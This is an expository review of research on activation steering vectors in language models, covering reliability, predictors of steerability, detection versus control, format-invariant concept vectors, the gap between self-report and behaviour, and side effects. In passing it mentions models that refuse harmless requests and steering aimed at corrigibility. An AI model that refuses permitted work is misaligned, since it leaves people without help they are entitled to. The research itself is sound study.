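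The bias appeared even though the training examples used each letter equally often for the matching answer. Balancing the letters cancels a fixed letter direction, but the vector's effect can still depend on the letter. Suppose the slope is 1.3 when the matching answer is A and −0.3 when it is B. The average slope is 0.5, so the vector seems to work, but it has the opposite of its intended effect on half of the questions. The answer format explained a large part of the variation between questions in some datasets, while most of the variation in others remained unexplained.

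The same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both models. Dataset steerability in Llama and Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.77, although the models differ in size, architecture and training data. Vectors also kept much of their effect when the researchers changed the prompt to encourage or discourage the behaviour. Steerability before and after these changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen.

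Tan and colleagues suggested that a model might not represent the difficult behaviours linearly, or might treat each as several behaviours. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, also considered non-linear representations a plausible cause of some failures.

### Seven kinds of training prompt

Better training prompts might produce more reliable vectors. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 multiple-choice datasets from the same collection. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13, making each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 other questions. They counted an input as backward if adding the vector once lowered its gap by any amount.

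The researchers built each prompt from one or more of three parts: an answer filled in at the end, an instruction, and five example questions with answers. This gives seven combinations, since the positive and negative prompts would be identical if all three parts were left out. For corrigibility, the positive instruction tells the model to respond as someone willing to accept changes to its goals, and the negative one discourages this. When a prompt had no answer filled in, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model would answer.

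Every prompt type increased the average gap, and none was clearly the best. Depending on the prompt type, 29–43% of inputs moved backward. The share varied more between datasets, from 3% to 50%. Joschka Braun's longer thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports separate results for the six most and six least steerable datasets. On the most steerable, the average gap rose by 2.12–3.15 and 9.5–22.5% of inputs moved backward, depending on the prompt type. On the least steerable, about half of inputs moved backward, and some prompt types lowered the average gap.

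Pairs of vectors made from the same questions but with different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some differed greatly. This fits the argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that quite different vectors can have the same effect on behaviour.

Mostly the same datasets were difficult across prompt types, with correlations often above 0.8. The results for individual questions were much less consistent. The ranking of questions by the effect of the five-example vector even correlated negatively with the rankings from many other prompt types. One vector may therefore work on a question where another steers the model in the wrong direction, so the failures are not simply due to questions that no vector can steer.

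All the tests used questions without instructions or examples, as in the original CAA method. This may have put vectors from the more elaborate prompts at a disadvantage.

### Agreement and separation

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predicted how well a vector would work. One is how closely the pairs agree in direction. Write $\Delta_i$ for the positive activation minus the negative activation in pair $i$, and $v$ for the average of these differences. The agreement is their average cosine similarity with $v$:

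$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\Delta_i, v).$$

The other is how well the positive and negative activations separate along $v$. The researchers projected all the activations onto this line and calculated

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of each set's positions. If both sets follow bell curves of equal width, a $d'$ of 2 leaves 16% of each set on the wrong side of the midpoint, and a $d'$ of 4 leaves about 2%. Adding $v$ once moves the negative average exactly onto the positive one. When the sets overlap heavily, this movement is small compared with the differences between inputs.

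Higher agreement or separation was associated with a larger average steering effect and a smaller share of inputs on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect. The rank correlations were statistically significant for both measures and both outcomes.

The agreement was low, judging by the lengths measured in the thesis. The average component of the differences along $v$ equals the length of $v$, so if the differences are about equally long, the agreement is roughly the length of $v$ divided by the length of a typical difference. A typical difference was about twice as long as $v$ in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable, which implies agreements of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even in the most steerable datasets, a typical difference pointed about 60 degrees away from $v$.

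The relative spread in the lengths of the difference vectors was similar in easy and difficult datasets. Braun concludes that most of the unreliability comes from variation in the vectors' directions rather than their lengths.

The thesis also measured separation along directions from logistic regression and LDA. Even difficult datasets usually separated without overlap along the LDA direction, but this is weak evidence because the test used the same 1,000 activations that had determined the direction. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even with random labels. Separation along the LDA direction had no significant correlation with separation along the difference of means, so the LDA result does not confirm the main result.

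### High agreement without reliable steering

Agreement measures whether the pairs point the same way, but not whether they point towards the intended concept. When the prompts contained only an instruction, a vector from ten pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.96–1.00 with the vector from the full set on all 36 datasets. With filled-in answers alone, the figure was as low as 0.19. If the differences scatter randomly around their average, reaching 0.96 with ten pairs requires an agreement of about 0.7. That is well above the agreement of the most steerable datasets with filled-in answers, yet the instruction vectors did not steer more reliably.

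The likely reason is that all the positive prompts for a dataset share one instruction and all the negative prompts share another, so the instructions contribute nearly the same thing to the activation difference in every pair. That contribution may include the behaviour, but also other differences between the instructions. Because these confounds always occur with the concept, they make the activation differences agree more closely.

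A high average can also hide a minority of pairs that disagree. Suppose 80% of the differences are (1, 0) and 20% are (−0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. Then

$$v = 0.8\,(1, 0) + 0.2\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (0.68, 0.16).$$

The first group has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with $v$. The second group, a fifth of the pairs, has a cosine similarity of −0.40, so it points partly against $v$. The average over all pairs is still 0.70, but the full distribution of cosines would show the second group.

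Even with perfect agreement, the vector could lower the gap for some inputs, because agreement describes only the vector, and the vector's effect on later layers can vary between inputs.

### Six newer models

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extended the comparison to six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The study used 38 datasets: 26 about personality and attitudes, five about different kinds of truth and seven about safety. Half of each dataset supplied the vector and the other half tested it. The researchers calculated steerability as the slope of the average gap for many combinations of dataset and layer, and compared it with four measures:

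- **Signal-to-noise ratio:** the squared length of $v$ divided by the total variance within the two sets.
- **Agreement:** the average cosine similarity between the pair differences and $v$.
- **Manifold capacity:** how few dimensions a random projection can have and still keep the two clouds of activations separable.
- **Intrinsic dimension:** an estimate of how many dimensions the pair differences occupy.

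The table shows the range of each measure's correlation with steerability across the six models. The last column uses artificial data with a known concept direction. It gives each measure's rank correlation with how closely the difference of means matched that direction.

| Measure | Correlation | Rank correlation | Match with true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.91 |
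| Agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 | −0.42 |

The paper names the signal-to-noise ratio as the best predictor. The ratio had the higher ordinary correlation in five of the six models, but agreement had the higher rank correlation in all six, by 0.01 to 0.05. The two measures' rank correlations remained about equal after the researchers controlled for differences between layers or between datasets.

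A short calculation explains why they perform so similarly. If the two members of a pair vary independently, the average squared length of a difference is the squared length of $v$ plus the variance of both sets. If the differences are also about equally long, then

$$\text{agreement} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{1 + \mathrm{SNR}}},$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. An agreement of 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 1/3. Under these conditions, both measures would rank the datasets identically. In real pairs, the shared question adds variance to both sets but cancels in the differences, so the rankings can differ.

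In these results, Braun and colleagues' finding about agreement also holds for newer models and more kinds of data. But the slope of the average gap does not show how many inputs move backward. It also depends on the length of $v$. If the response is linear, doubling the length doubles the slope. When the differences between pairs point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average, which shortens $v$ and lowers the slope even if the direction of $v$ is right. On the personality datasets, the squared length of $v$ alone had rank correlations of 0.44–0.74 with steerability. The share of inputs that move backward does not depend on length if the response is linear, because a longer vector changes the size of each effect but not its sign.

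In the artificial data, agreement was low when a concept was weak compared with the other features, even though every concept was a straight direction by construction. Low agreement by itself is therefore not evidence of a non-linear representation. This complicates Braun's explanation that low agreement comes from behaviours that a single direction cannot represent well.

But those other features had the same average strength in both sets, so the difference of means contained sampling noise and no systematic confound. The experiment shows that the measures can detect noise, but a confound can improve them while making the vector less aligned with the concept. In the earlier example with a concept of length 1 and a perpendicular confound of length 2, suppose the confound occurs in every positive example and no negative one. The signal-to-noise ratio becomes five times as large, while the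 vector's cosine similarity with the concept falls from 1 to 0.45.

### Confounds, sub-concepts and curves

A vector can point in the right direction even when agreement is low. Suppose each difference is the concept direction plus unrelated variation that averages to zero. With an agreement of 0.25, the variation is almost four times as long as the concept component. Averaging over 250 pairs removes most of that variation, and the resulting vector has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the concept direction. For most of Braun's datasets, vectors had nearly stopped changing by 150 pairs, so more examples of the same kind would probably not have prevented most of the backward effects.

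A confound that varies between pairs is one possible cause. If researchers can label the property, they can check whether it predicts which inputs move backward, as Tan and colleagues did with answer letters, then write new pairs that hold it fixed and see whether agreement rises and fewer inputs reverse. Braun's comparison of prompt types cannot rule out such confounds, because all seven types used the same questions and answers. If the questions about a behaviour also differ in tone or difficulty, adding instructions or examples does not remove that difference. Braun concludes that better training data probably cannot make these behaviours reliably steerable, but tested only changes to the surrounding prompt.

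If a behaviour consists of several sub-concepts, the differences should fall into groups, pointing in similar directions within each group but not across groups. Truth shows this pattern across affirmative and negated sentences in some models. A separate vector for each group should then work on new inputs of the same kind. The two clusters of slopes on the immediate-reward dataset fit this explanation, but a strong bias towards one answer letter would also produce two clusters. *IDEEA* (2026) treats using one vector for every input as a central limitation of ordinary steering, and instead chooses a direction by matching the input to a cluster of activations.

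If cluster-specific vectors steer better than a single vector, the inputs may form separate groups, or they may lie on a curve, which short straight steps can approximate. On a curve, the best steering direction changes gradually from one input to the next. The days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, are an extreme case. Each step from one day to the next points in a different direction, and if the days are evenly spaced, the seven steps add up to zero. The difference of means between "the next day" and "the same day" would therefore be zero, even though a rotation could move every day to the next. To distinguish a curve from separate groups, researchers could check whether nearby inputs share a best direction, whether that direction changes smoothly between distant inputs, and whether a rotation steers better than a set of fixed vectors.

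Measurements of intrinsic dimension give little support to either explanation. If curves or many sub-concepts caused most failures, datasets whose differences occupy more dimensions should generally be harder to steer. The personality datasets followed this pattern in five of the six models, with rank correlations from −0.05 to −0.41. On the truthfulness and safety datasets, the correlation was positive in all six models, so datasets with more dimensions tended to be easier to steer.

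Overlap with other concepts may also contribute. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that sparse autoencoder latents tended to steer less well when another latent had a similar direction. The rank correlation was −0.49 in the strongest case.

The choice of layer can also make a concept look non-linear. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied a model's final output step to activations from earlier layers and checked whether the correct answer received the highest score. In five models, across 24 concepts with two possible answers, a concept's best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86–0.91 with its largest steering effect. Billa also trained a small non-linear network to recover the answer from the same activations. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", the network recovered 91% of answers at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, while the output step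 recovered none before layer 18. Adding a difference of means at layer 13 had almost no effect.

Billa interprets the gap between the two tests as evidence of non-linear encoding, but the output step is only one linear readout. A concept could be encoded linearly at layer 5, along a direction that later layers rotate before the output step uses it. Showing that the encoding is non-linear would also require training a linear probe at that layer and finding that it fails where the non-linear network succeeds.

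## Whether a direction that detects a concept also controls it

Billa's experiment showed that a model's activations can contain an answer that steering barely changes, so a direction that detects a concept may not control it. A direction detects a concept if the activations produced by ordinary text lie further along it when the concept is present. It controls the concept if adding it to the activations changes the output in the intended way, which depends on how later layers respond.

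### How the two come apart

Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first is larger for French text, but later layers ignore it. The second is also larger for French text, and later layers use it to choose the language of the reply. The third is always zero on ordinary text, but later layers would respond strongly to a change in it. French texts average (3, 1, 0), English texts average (0, 0, 0), and the model's score for replying in French is

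$$s = g^{T}a, \qquad g = (0, 1, 2).$$

The table compares five vectors of length 1. A larger gap between the two averages means better detection, as long as the noise is the same in every direction.

| Vector | Gap between French and English texts | Change in $s$ when added |
|---|---|---|
| First entry only | 3 | 0 |
| Second entry only | 1 | 1 |
| Third entry only | 0 | 2 |
| Difference of means | 3.16 | 0.32 |
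| Along $g$ | 0.45 | 2.24 |

The first entry detects French well but has no effect on the reply, while the third affects the reply but does not detect French well. The difference of means is the best detector of the five, but it steers weakly because most of its length lies along an entry that later layers do not use.

Gradient descent favours control over detection because the score rises fastest along $g$, so a vector that starts at zero first moves in that direction. In a real network, $g$ varies between inputs, and training follows its average. In this example, the trained vector has seven times the effect of the difference of means but one seventh of the gap. It also relies on the third entry, which French text never changes.

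Control also leaves much of the vector undetermined. If $g^{T}w = 0$, then adding $w$ to a steering vector $v$ does not change the score:

$$g^{T}(v + w) = g^{T}v.$$

With 4,096 entries and a single score, such vectors $w$ fill a space of 4,095 dimensions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* found a similar freedom in experiments, where adding a perpendicular vector to a steering vector only slightly weakened its effect. If the added vector is as long as the original, their sum points 45 degrees away from the original.

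### Averaged and trained vectors on AxBench

*AxBench* (2025), which introduced the steering benchmark of that name, measured both detection and control of concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The difference of means did best at detection, with a score of 0.942, where random guessing scores 0.5. A linear probe scored 0.940.

In the steering test, the models answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed them towards a concept. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. For example, ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5.

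| Method | What it changes | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model receives | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (a form of finetuning) | Activations, through a trained edit that depends on the activation | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, by adding one trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Activations, by adding one averaged vector | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Activations, by adding the classifier's weights | 0.098 |

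The last three methods all add a single vector, so the gaps between their scores come from how researchers computed that vector. The difference of means and the probe detected concepts almost equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering. This fits the earlier point that the direction that classifies best need not point along the concept. ReFT-r1, which is trained both to detect the concept and to write text that contains it, scored more than twice as high at steering as the difference of means.

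Hewitt advises safety researchers to focus on whatever works best for controlling and monitoring models. On AxBench, a vector computed by averaging is good enough for monitoring but a poor choice for control, so the two goals call for different vectors.

The AxBench scores are weaker evidence about concepts such as honesty. AxBench took its concepts from sparse autoencoder latents, and many of them are topics without an opposite, like the Golden Gate Bridge. The steered model is supposed to include the concept even where it does not fit the question. Prompting may have an advantage in such a test, because a prompted model can mention the topic only in some parts of its answer, while a fixed vector changes the activations at every position.

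Later work has narrowed some of the gaps. *On representation steering* (2025), a post by one of AxBench's creators, described newer steering methods as promising but not a breakthrough, and advised researchers to always compare against a prompt first. The covariance filter that removed a planted topic confound also steered much better than the plain difference of means. The difference of means may therefore be weak partly because of confounds in the examples, which a better comparison set could also reduce.

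Sparse autoencoders did worse on AxBench than simple baselines such as the difference of means. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) traces much of this to the labels researchers used to choose a latent for each concept, which came from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue that mostly describes latents by the texts that activate them. When latents were chosen using labels from another method, the autoencoders steered about as well as AxBench's baseline for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains small additions to a model's weights. A description of what activates a latent can evidently be a poor predictor of how the latent affects the output.

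### The attention heads that drive a task

AxBench compared different ways of computing a vector from the same activations. Detection and control can also come from different parts of a model. After the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model continues with "dirty" without instructions to give opposites. This is called in-context learning. Earlier work traced it to a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token's position to another. The sum of these heads' outputs is called a function vector, and adding it to the model's activations on a different prompt can make the model perform the same task.

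Because function vectors work across prompts, researchers often treated them as representations of the underlying concept. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether these vectors stay the same when the prompt's format changes. They used seven relations between words, including antonyms, synonyms, plurals, and cause and effect. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

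To find the heads that drive a task, they broke the pattern in a prompt, for instance by writing "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The head's causal effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$P(y \mid \text{broken prompt, head replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{broken prompt}).$$

The function vectors came from the heads with the largest average effect across all relations and formats. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular.

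In a second search, the researchers looked for heads whose outputs depend on the relation and not on the format, regardless of the heads' causal effects. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They calculated the rank correlation between these similarities and a list with a 1 for each pair that shares a relation and a 0 for every other pair. This is a form of representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience.

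For example, four prompts could cover antonyms and synonyms, each in an open-ended and a multiple-choice version. They form six pairs, two of which share a relation. A head that gives similar outputs only for those two pairs scores 1. A head that gives similar outputs only for the two pairs with the same format scores −0.5. Opiełka and colleagues call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

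The two searches selected mostly different heads, though in similar layers. In every model, the top 20 heads from each search had at most four in common. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two top-100 lists shared 28 heads, compared with about ten expected by chance among the model's 1,024 heads. Only a few heads had a measurable effect, however, so the lower rankings in the causal list mean little.

Replacing a head's output with an average from the same format might favour heads that depend on format, so the researchers repeated the search with averages from a different format, such as open-ended averages in multiple-choice prompts. They found the same function-vector heads and none of the concept-vector heads.

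#### Steering within and across formats

In the steering test, each prompt contained three examples of one relation, followed by two English-to-French translations and a new word. Without steering, the models tended to translate the word. The researchers added a vector for the first relation at the last token and measured how much the probability of the matching English answer rose.

The table shows one case in Llama 3.1 70B, where the word was "salty" and the relation was antonyms. Without steering, the model gave 49% probability to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". Each cell shows the token whose probability rose most and the increase in percentage points.

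| Prompts used to make the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Function vectors steered more strongly when both prompts were open-ended and in English. Those from French prompts pushed the model towards French antonyms ("su" begins *sucré*, French for "sweet"), and those from multiple-choice prompts made it produce the bracket that precedes an answer letter. Concept vectors usually had smaller effects but kept pushing towards the same English words. Across the four models, changing the format altered the steered predictions less with concept vectors than with function vectors, particularly for multiple choice.

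Although stable, concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples, so they seem to help a model choose between tasks it has already recognised more than they start a task. The choice of heads is one possible reason for the bracket and the French words. Another is that a function vector is an average without a subtraction, so it keeps whatever the prompts have in common. Subtracting the average for other relations in the same format would cancel any fixed contribution from that format.

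These vectors are consistent with the argument that no single vector can turn every word into its opposite. The antonym vector leaves "salty" in place and pushes the model towards the task of producing an antonym, which later layers then apply to the word.

### What a model reports and what it does

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether one vector changes a trait both in what a model says about itself and in what it does. They steered four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families.

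Two games that psychologists use with people measured the models' behaviour. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how many times to pump up a balloon. Each extra card or pump increases both the possible reward and the risk of losing it. The self-reports came from a general personality questionnaire and another with direct questions about willingness to take risks. The models answered the questionnaires and played the games in separate contexts, so neither could influence the other.

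The researchers made vectors in nine ways, mostly as differences of means, and sorted the methods into four families by the source of the examples. In both settings, they added each vector at the same layers and the same dose, which was one standard deviation of the model's ordinary activations along the vector. They measured an effect as the difference between adding and subtracting the vector, in units of the standard deviation that random vectors produced. They counted only effects above 3.5 units as real. The table gives the median effect for each family.

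| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 6.2 | 33.4 on risk, 6.9 on personality |
| The model's own cautious and bold choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take or avoid risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles that never mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The descriptions and profiles affected self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and game, but had no real effect on behaviour in any of them. For example, a model steered to describe itself as a thrill-seeker did not reliably take more risks. Doses up to eight times the original did not change this.

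The vectors from the model's own choices had by far the largest effect on behaviour, but only 7% of that effect carried over to the other game. "Turning over more cards" or "pumping more often" therefore describes these vectors better than "risk-taking" does.

#### Lexical shortcuts

Only the vectors from task instructions moved both outputs. One of these instructions told the model to "flip as many cards as possible", so its vector might represent large numbers rather than risk. To test for such shortcuts, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 directions for the games' wording, quantities, answer formats and agreement with questionnaire items, and removed the part of each steering vector that lay along them.

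The instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% confidence interval 18–47%), and most of the loss came from removing quantities. The remaining effect never exceeded the threshold for a real effect, even at eight times the original dose. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect on behaviour. The effects on self-report fell to 64–66% of their original size.

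Although the figure is 32%, some of the other 68% may also have had to do with risk, because in both games the riskier choice is also the larger number. The researchers acknowledge that removing the direction for quantity could therefore remove part of the intended behaviour. Here the concept and the confound always occur together. A game in which the player chose how many cards to leave face down would separate them, because the riskier answer would be the smaller number.

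#### Moving the two in opposite directions

Vectors that changed behaviour were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-report. Removing from a vector everything it shared with vectors for the other output left 92–102% of its effect. But removing the directions of other vectors for the same output from the model's activations at every layer reduced the effects on that output to 32–61% of their original size. Vectors that start out in different directions can therefore still depend on some of the same later computation.

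The researchers also added a vector for behaviour to one for self-report. The sum moved behaviour and self-report in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, and in at least 69% for every model. Agreement between a questionnaire and a game is therefore weak evidence that a single disposition produces both.

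Many of the multiple-choice questions used to test contrastive activation addition ask what a model would agree to or which statements it endorses, so they are closer to the risk-taking study's questionnaires than to its games. A vector that raises the corrigibility score on such questions may change only how the model describes itself. The study covers one trait in fairly small models, and each game consisted of single decisions, so it does not show how often this happens with other traits or in longer tasks.

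### Effects on other behaviours

Even a vector that controls its target may change something else. Moving words along one antonym axis also shifted them on other axes in proportion to the overlap between the axes, but overlap between two vectors does not show how much a model's answers will change. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured such side effects on models' answers using 17 datasets, five steering methods and two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

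They steered three target behaviours: social bias, hallucination and harmful content. Their measure of effectiveness compares each change with the room for improvement. If $y_b$ is the score on behaviour $b$ without steering, between 0 and 1, the effectiveness for that behaviour is

$$\frac{y_b^{\text{steered}} - y_b}{1 - y_b}.$$

Rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and from 0.90 to 0.95 both give 0.5. The overall figure is the average over the target behaviours.

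A second measure, entanglement, is how much steering shifts scores on behaviours Siu and colleagues did not try to change. These included sycophancy, expert-level reasoning, belief in common misconceptions, moral judgment and political views. The researchers never built a vector from the datasets for these behaviours, so any shift was a side effect.

How well a method worked depended on the model and the target behaviour, and no method was best everywhere. Poor combinations of the three caused severe side effects, even though the researchers normally discarded any vector that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. One option they tested adds the vector only when the current activation resembles a chosen condition, which limits side effects on unrelated prompts but not on prompts that meet the condition.

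Average scores on unrelated tasks can miss changes closer to the target. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, therefore divide specificity, the requirement that steering change only its target, into three parts:

- **General specificity** is whether the model still writes fluently and does well on unrelated tasks.
- **Control specificity** is whether behaviours closely related to the target stay the same.
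- **Robust specificity** is whether those related behaviours also stay the same on unfamiliar kinds of input.

Goyal and Daumé measure each effect as the steered model's score minus the original model's score. Their case study uses models that refuse harmless requests because these sound dangerous. The target is to answer such requests, and the related behaviour is to keep refusing harmful ones. Across five steering methods and four models, steering generally achieved its target, mostly preserved general abilities, and often preserved the related behaviour on familiar inputs. It failed the robustness test, even when the examples used to make the vector included the related behaviour.

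A side effect can go unnoticed in an average because it depends on the input. If a vector raises the score for a second behaviour by 0.3 on half of the test inputs and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the average side effect is zero. New inputs may all resemble the second half, and the vector would then lower the score on all of them.
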